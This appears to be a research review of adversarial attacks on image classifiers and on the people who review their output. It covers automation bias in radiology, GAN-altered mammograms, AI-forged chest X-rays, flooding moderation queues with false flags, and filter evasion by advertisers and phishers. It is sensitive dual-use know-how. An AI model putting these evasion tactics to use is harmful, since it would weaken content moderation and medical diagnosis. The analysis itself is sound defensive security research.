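### Trusting the model's wrong answer

Professional reviewers often see the model's answer beside the image. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such an answer and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). They rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks.

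The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
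|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions may come from the correct ones helping them. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated and gave many wrong suggestions. The experiment still resembles a real attack in one respect, because a normally reliable model fails on the image the attacker has chosen and the reviewer has good reason to trust the model.

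In a smaller trial, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%.

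Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, apparently three people reading ten scans each. That is weak evidence that experience fully protects reviewers, especially since wrong advice affected the most experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainees in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some of the trainees might have given the same answer unaided, so a comparison without AI is useful.

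None of these experiments used adversarial images, but this matters less when the perturbations are faint. If a reviewer cannot see the perturbation, an attacked scan looks like an ordinary scan with a wrong answer beside it, which is what these readers had. The results probably apply less well to content moderation. Mammograms are difficult to rate, so readers give weight to a second opinion, but a moderator looking at an obvious nude has little reason to believe an incorrect label.

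Reviewers can also trust a model too little, an error called algorithmic aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both this error and its opposite, automation bias. An attacker might exploit algorithmic aversion by causing a few conspicuous failures, after which reviewers could start to ignore the model's correct warnings.

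In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) article, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Probabilities may help with ordinary errors, but they probably offer little protection against attacks, because an attacker can make the model highly confident in the wrong answer, as Göpfert and colleagues did. A reviewer could instead record a judgement before seeing the model's answer, though this would take longer.

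### Tumours added to and removed from scans

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used two generative adversarial networks (GANs) to change what mammograms showed. In a GAN, one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks. One GAN inserted cancerous-looking tissue into healthy mammograms, and the other removed cancerous tissue from mammograms of women with cancer.

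They tested the altered images on a cancer-detection model that they had trained themselves on mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center.

| Original mammogram | Model correct before the change | Diagnosis flipped by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, later removed | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| No cancer, later inserted | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| Total | 363 of 438 (82.9%) | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

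The 69.1% is not comparable with the success rates of attacks that add faint noise. If an altered mammogram no longer shows a tumour, a model that labels it "no cancer" has labelled the image correctly, even though the patient has cancer. A radiologist who trusted the image would make the same wrong diagnosis.

#### What the radiologists noticed

Five radiologists who specialised in breast imaging then judged whether images were real or fake, with "unsure" as a third option. They did not make diagnoses. After two sets of real images, they judged 436 images, half real and half fake. They then studied 100 training examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two. After this training, they judged 440 new images, half of them fake.

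| Experience | Fakes identified, before training | After | Real images recognised, before | After | Overall accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% | 61% | 58% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% | 58% | 57% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% | 67% | 75% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% | 53% | 46% |

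The radiologists identified 29% to 71% of the fakes before training and 27% to 70% afterwards. Two identified clearly more after training, one identified fewer and two hardly changed. The radiologist with 13 years of experience gained 14 percentage points on the fakes but lost 16 on the real images, so the training seems to have made this reader more suspicious of all images. Overall accuracy rose for only one of the five.

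Zhou and colleagues are more hopeful about training. They argue that catching more fakes is worth some false alarms on real images, which would take relatively little time to check. But when five radiologists viewed 100 mammograms, all real, without being told their origin, three of them recognised only 53% to 60% as real. The images' reduced resolution may have made them look odd.

Spending longer on each image did not reliably improve accuracy. On the first mixed set, the most accurate radiologist was the fastest, at about 7 seconds per image, and the least accurate was the slowest, at about 19 seconds.

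The study shows how well radiologists detect this kind of forgery when asked to look for it. In normal work, they are looking for cancer, and they can consult a patient's notes and earlier scans, which might reveal that a tumour had appeared or vanished implausibly. The results therefore cannot show how many wrong diagnoses such images would cause.

#### Faint noise is a different problem

The detection rates don't apply to faint noise either, because noise leaves a tumour visible and adds no false one. Zhou and colleagues expect experts to catch such attacks easily, since the model's answer would conflict with what the scan shows. They did not test this expectation, which assumes that the radiologist trusts the scan over the model. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, less experienced readers usually rated the mammogram incorrectly when the advice was wrong.

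Software can be better than people at detecting adversarial noise. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (2023), Joel, Avesta and colleagues attacked classifiers of medical scans using PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.004, or about one step out of 255. Accuracy on mammograms fell from 76.4% to 23.9%. A network trained to separate attacked images from clean ones was 100% accurate on mammograms and 90.0% accurate on brain scans. It did worse on even smaller perturbations, and the attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

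#### Forged chest X-rays

People can now forge scans with general-purpose image generators instead of specially trained GANs. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two such generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to make 1,280 chest X-rays showing disease. They made half from a written description alone and half from a description and a real healthy X-ray. Four radiologists viewed these one at a time, mixed with 320 real X-rays of diseased patients, without knowing which were real.

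The radiologists identified 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly called 7.6% of the real images fake. They caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray, probably because the real image supplied convincing anatomy and texture. They later compared each X-ray-based fake they had missed with a real X-ray, and picked out the fake 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's generator and 84.4% for Google's, where guessing would give 50%. A hospital would rarely have a matching real image for comparison.

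This evidence concerns forgery, not adversarial attacks, because nobody optimised the images to fool a diagnostic model or tested them on one. Wang and colleagues mainly warn of fraud, such as altering one's own healthy X-ray to support an insurance claim. They recommend digital signatures and records of each image's origin instead of relying on visual inspection. Signatures could also expose tampering like that of Zhou and colleagues, provided the hospital signed the scan before the attacker altered it.

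### More false alarms than reviewers can handle

In the X-ray study, 80% of the images were fake. Fakes would be much rarer in practice, so most alarms would be false. If 100 of 100,000 X-rays were fake and radiologists performed as they did in the study, they would catch 45 fakes and wrongly question about 7,600 real images. About one alarm in 170 would be correct. Radiologists who expected few fakes would probably raise fewer false alarms, but they might also miss more fakes.

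An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. Shi and colleagues did this by altering harmless pictures so that guard models flagged them. Researchers do not appear to have measured experimentally how large numbers of such pictures affect a moderation team, but the effect on the team's capacity is easy to calculate.

Suppose a team can review 5,000 images a day and normally receives 4,000 flagged images, 400 of them harmful. If it catches 90% of the harmful ones, it removes 360. An attacker then gets another 16,000 harmless images flagged. The team can now review only a quarter of the queue, and if it chooses at random, it sees about 100 harmful images and removes about 90. The other 15,000 images are left for the next day.

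If the platform leaves images up while they await review, harmful ones stay visible for longer. If it hides them, thousands of people temporarily lose access to harmless pictures. The attack is less effective if moderators can clear obviously harmless images quickly, or if software groups similar alarms so that one decision covers many.

Staff cuts make it easier to overload a review team. Meta employees quoted in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) said that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds. If the team in the example lost half its capacity, it could review only 2,500 of its usual 4,000 images, even without an attack. At Meta, AI has taken over some of the work, so fewer moderators don't necessarily mean a longer queue.

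### The missing test of working moderators

No published study seems to have tested how working moderators, under their normal time pressure, judge images optimised to fool a filter. The closest studies each lack an essential part of that test.

In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) had online workers moderate blurred images to find out how much detail a platform could hide while still letting moderators identify objectionable content. The blur was meant to protect moderators from distress, but a moderator who sees only a blurred copy may be unable to spot signs of tampering.

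*ReVision* (2026) tested software that edits AI-generated pictures to replace unacceptable content, such as weapons or nudity. Thirty-five annotators looked for such content in 18 original and 18 edited images. They recognised it in 95.56% of judgements on the originals and, excluding generic identifications, in 10.16% of judgements on the edited versions. The software was meant to stop people from seeing the content, whereas someone evading a filter usually wants them to see it.

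A direct test would give moderators a realistic mixture of images, most of them harmless, at their usual pace. Some moderators would see a harmful image in its original form, and others would see it after an attack had made the filter pass it. The difference between the two groups' miss rates would measure the effect of the perturbation. Half of each group would also see the filter's answer, which would show how far a wrong "safe" label influenced them. The test would also need harmless images that an attack had caused the filter to flag, since moderators can wrongly remove those.

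## Attacks found in use and what practitioners report

People outside the laboratory alter images to get past filters. In the cases researchers have collected, they mostly used noise, blur, stickers and other visible changes. Researchers have not traced any of these cases to a nearly invisible, optimised perturbation. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the laboratory attacks unimportant, partly because obvious attacks are easier to find.

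### Altered advertisements on social media

For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched two Chinese platforms for pornographic pictures that advertisers had altered to evade filters. Such pictures promote gambling sites, illegal pharmacies and similar businesses. Between March and August 2018, they collected 3,813,888 images from the 63 busiest forums on Baidu Tieba and 228,810 from comments on popular accounts on Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. On Tieba, they checked the newest posts continuously to catch images before anyone deleted them.

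Their software kept only images with text or a QR code, since an advertisement needs contact details. It then examined each person in an image separately, because advertisers have to leave some of the content visible to attract customers. Finally, it ran the remaining images through four existing detectors and counted an image only if at least one of them missed it.

The search found 4,353 altered images, about one in every 930 collected. In a test on 250 altered and 250 other images, the software caught 85% of the altered ones, and 91% of the images it flagged were altered. The 91% figure doesn't apply to the search, where altered images were far rarer. However, the researchers describe the 4,353 images as confirmed, and they inspected them all for signs of optimised attacks.

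The table shows the changes they identified. Some images had more than one.

| Change | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Part of the picture covered | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Overlaid texture | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency | 46 | 1.0% |

Each detector caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images, and 35.6% got past all four. These figures overstate how effective the alterations were, because the study left out every altered image that all four detectors caught.

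Yuan and colleagues also looked for high-quality images that had evaded all four detectors with almost no visible change, and found none. They could have missed a perturbation that also fooled their own software, or one designed for a single platform's filter that the other detectors would have caught. The result is good evidence that nearly invisible attacks were rare in this trade in 2018, but it doesn't rule them out.

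The advertisers relied on volume. They posted one picture 4,171 times from 251 accounts across 48 forums, and one campaign used 1,325 images to promote a group of sexual apps. Of the 3,552 accounts that posted altered images, 1,676 had been stolen from ordinary users. Debenedetti and colleagues counted bans against query attacks, but bans could matter much less to attackers who use stolen accounts.

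### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied phishing pages from a security company whose detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which the company's experts had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small number of the others, and the techniques they found had been known for decades. The paper's project page provides screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

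Draganovic and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that study, received hundreds of such pages from a security company in late 2022. They describe most of the pages as poorly made and think most people would have suspected something.

The figure of 9,000 is not a count of deliberate attacks on the detector, because a page can confuse a detector by accident if it looks unlike the training data, and its maker may not have known the detector existed. The sample also comes from the queue for uncertain cases, which an attacker optimising a page would try to avoid, so it is a poor place to look for optimised attacks.

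In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security filter at five companies over ten months. This avoids the problem with the queue, but the researchers knew of these messages only through recipients who had recognised and reported them, so any message that fooled both the filters and the recipient would be missing.

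### Crimes and researchers' demonstrations

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists cases described as real-world attacks, but researchers carried out many of them.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, most of them from ATLAS and the rest from well-known research.

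| Case | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Malicious files passed an antivirus product | Outsiders, who reported it to the company |
| An email spam filter failed against an attack built on a copy of it | Outsiders, who reported it to the company |
| A face-recognition company left its code and data exposed online | The company itself |
| A printed pattern on a hat defeated face recognition | Academic researchers |
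| Added sound fooled a system that recognises speakers | Academic researchers |
| Queries to a translation service were enough to copy its model | Academic researchers |
| Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results | Disputed by Microsoft |
| Fraudsters passed a face check at a Chinese government tax office | Criminals |

Only the tax fraud was a clear crime against an image system. The fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass as other people in a system that approved invoices, and obtained $77 million. Their pictures were adversarial images in the broad sense, because the fraudsters made them to get a false match. But a deepfake works by looking like the right person and need not exploit a weakness specific to the model. This case is therefore not evidence that criminals use calculated perturbations.

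The list is also a poor measure of how often people evade models. Raff and colleagues excluded cases in which attackers relied on human effort alone, which would leave out much of the crude evasion found on Tieba and Weibo. Their most recent cases date from 2021, so the list provides no evidence about later crimes.

As late as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeated a similar claim from an earlier paper, that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid such detection. It did not make a new search for evidence. Intrusion detectors also differ from image filters, which often accept files from anyone.

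### What practitioners report

In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 11 industries. According to Raff and colleagues, only six were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. That count measures how prepared the companies were and doesn't show how often they were attacked.

An earlier survey led by Grosse recorded some cases of evasion in use. Grosse and colleagues describe the security incidents it found as few, and suggest that one reason may be that outsiders have too little access to most systems to attack them. In their later survey of 271 practitioners, run from April to July 2023, they also asked how easily participants would notice an attack. They discarded the answers, which centred on the middle of a 100-point scale and carried too little information. Without such an estimate, a low number of reported incidents could mean either few attacks or poor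 detection.

The table compares the number of queries that survey participants' systems allowed outsiders with the fewest that each of 11 published black-box attacks needed. Another 19.1% of participants did not answer.

| Queries allowed | Share of participants | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | About 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
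| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | About 16% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that papers assume more queries than attackers usually get. This is true for most systems, where an outsider could send fewer than 100 queries or none. They base the conclusion on most of the attacks falling in a range that few companies allow, but an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. About 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, enough for ten of the 11 attacks.

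Only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders full access, meaning both the model and the ability to submit inputs, while 34.6% allowed inputs but withheld the model. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but could not see the model's answers, so they could use only transfer attacks or guesswork. Participants who knew more about AI security did not restrict access more than others.

These figures cover AI systems in general. More than half of the participants worked with inputs of at most 1,000 values, while even a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. A service that moderates or labels the public's pictures must accept images from outsiders, so the figures probably understate outsiders' access to such services.

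### Whether small perturbations match a real threat

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a product whose attackers must keep their changes undetectable. They argue that most papers on defences study an abstract game unrelated to any specific security concern. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) is more cautious, but also says it is unclear how the standard test applies to vision models in use.

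The advertisements on Tieba and Weibo support this criticism. Their intended viewers wanted to see the pictures, so the advertisers had no reason to hide the alterations. Phishing is a harder test because the victim must not become suspicious, but most of the pages that Draganovic and colleagues received were still easy to recognise.

Worst-case tests may reveal weaknesses before criminals find them, but Carlini and colleagues' case for testing against a fully informed attacker holds only if less informed attackers make the same kinds of change. A model trained to resist small pixel changes may still fail when someone covers part of a picture or turns it on its side. Laboratory work showed that accurate classifiers can fail on deliberately altered images, but most of it tested changes unlike those the advertisers used.

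A better argument for worst-case tests is that offenders may change their methods. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if an attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples and train on them. Random noise and stickers are such methods. Retraining works less well against an optimised attack, because the attacker can recalculate it for the new model. If defenders learn to catch crude alterations, attackers could therefore switch to optimised ones. Raff and colleagues also expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest option eventually if companies improve only their ordinary security.

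There is little sign that offenders have been quick to adopt newer methods. Spammers were evading filters with simple word changes in 2004, and in 2022 decades-old tricks still confused a commercial phishing detector. Most offenders have no reason to learn other methods as long as these work.

### Whether attackers use cheaper means

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers will choose the cheapest method that works, and that researchers measure cost badly. They reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three reported a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

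They illustrate the importance of labour with a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the winners may have spent more time. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023), an announcement of a talk by two of the same researchers, mentions 11 evasion tactics that phishers were using.

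The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* overstates the evidence. In a presentation of the paper, the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes to a malicious file and keep the best one. The Square Attack does much the same with images. Someone who posts several noisy versions of an advertisement and keeps using the one that survives is running a simple query attack by hand. A search of published images would find only the final version, which would probably look as if someone had added noise once. The noise in nearly half of the altered advertisements therefore shows that the method was visible, but not how the advertisers chose it.

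The same study offers some evidence that few advertisers used gradients. One of its four detectors was an open model that Yahoo released in 2017, so anyone could have computed gradients on it. If many advertisers had done so, their images should have evaded this detector especially well, but it caught 39.7% of them, the highest rate of the four. This evidence is indirect, because the advertisers had more reason to design their images to evade the platforms' own filters.

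### Whether ordinary controls are enough

Raff and colleagues suggest that, instead of building a robust model, most companies could require customers to register with a credit card, add rules written by people, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. They also point out that some attackers have easier options. For example, someone with enough access to a hospital's computers to alter a scan could alter the patient's record instead.

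Facebook's spam detection, as described by Apruzzese and colleagues, uses several such safeguards together. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, and few cases reach the deep learning model at the end. The system also combines the results of several layers and delays its response, which makes query attacks harder.

Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on ordinary images depends on how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues first assume that all errors cost the same, that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as on clean images. The two models then cost the same when

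z = A × p

where z is the loss of clean accuracy, A the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Bunzel's 30 defended ImageNet models were 8.52 percentage points less accurate than similar undefended ones. By this formula, a loss of that size would be worthwhile only if more than one input in ten were an attack.

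A missed attack may cost far more than an ordinary error, however, and robust models withstand only some attacks. If a missed attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error and the robust model is correct on a share r of attacked images, the two models cost the same when

k × p × r = (1 − p) × z

Bunzel's average for r on those ImageNet models was 46.69%. Altered advertisements made up 0.42% of the images collected from Weibo and 0.09% of those from Tieba. With these figures, a robust model would be worthwhile if a missed advertisement did at least 43 times as much harm as an ordinary error on Weibo, or about 205 times as much on Tieba. Such ratios are possible, because wrongly removing a holiday photograph might do a platform very little harm.

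But this calculation favours the robust model. It leaves out the extra computing needed for training, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. Bunzel's models were also tested on small pixel changes, and would probably do worse on covered or rotated pictures. A detector trained on the advertisers' methods would be a better purchase.

Account registration offers weak protection, since almost half of the accounts that posted altered advertisements were stolen. Grosse and colleagues note that query limits are easy to add, but about 16% of participants had none. In the tax fraud case, Raff and colleagues think that registering people in person and issuing them digital keys would have been safer than relying on their faces.

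They think the organisations that do need robust models include governments, which face attackers with enormous resources; banks, which face constant attacks; and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. A supplier that ships a model to customers' own machines also cannot rely on secrecy or query limits, because an attacker can take the product apart.

### How much goes unrecorded

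Another reply to all these critics is that a successful attack may leave no record. Suppose 1,000 images evade a filter, 900 through crude changes and 100 through optimised ones. If investigators identify half the crude attacks and 2% of the optimised ones, they will record 450 crude cases and two optimised ones. Optimised attacks would then make up 0.4% of recorded cases but 10% of all successful attacks.

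This could explain why optimised attacks are missing from incident databases, but it is not evidence that they happen. The argument is also weaker for some uses than for others. A pornographic advertisement with an invisible perturbation is still visibly pornographic, so users can complain and moderators can remove it, though they would probably record it as an ordinary filter error. But if someone alters an image to support a fraudulent claim, nobody may ever learn that the model was wrong.

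A company can estimate how much it is missing by checking a random sample of its model's decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If a share p of the images that a filter passes are prohibited, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Finding none in a sample of about 3,000 therefore gives 95% confidence that the share is below 0.1%. Reviewers compare each image's content with the filter's decision, so they can catch an error even if they cannot see the perturbation. They would not learn what caused the error, and the method works poorly where people cannot judge the content reliably, as with forged scans.

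### Open models and fewer reviewers

Raff and colleagues consider most white-box attacks impractical because the attacker would first have to steal the model. Open-weight models weaken this argument. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 7.7% of participants said their model was public, but 48.1% had started from someone else's model and trained it further. An attacker who identifies the original model can use it as a surrogate. Raff and colleagues accept that the common starting points for vision systems are easy to guess, but cite tests in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded no more than 33% of the time, compared with 100% with full access. That rate would still be enough for a spammer who can post many images.

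Automation also weakens the case for relying on ordinary controls, because some of them depend on human reviewers. A reviewer would spot most crude alterations at once, but reviewers will see fewer of them as platforms such as Meta hand more moderation to AI. This makes crude attacks more likely to succeed, so offenders would have even less reason to compute invisible ones. There could also be fewer reports of either kind of attack, unless platforms keep enough staff to check random samples.
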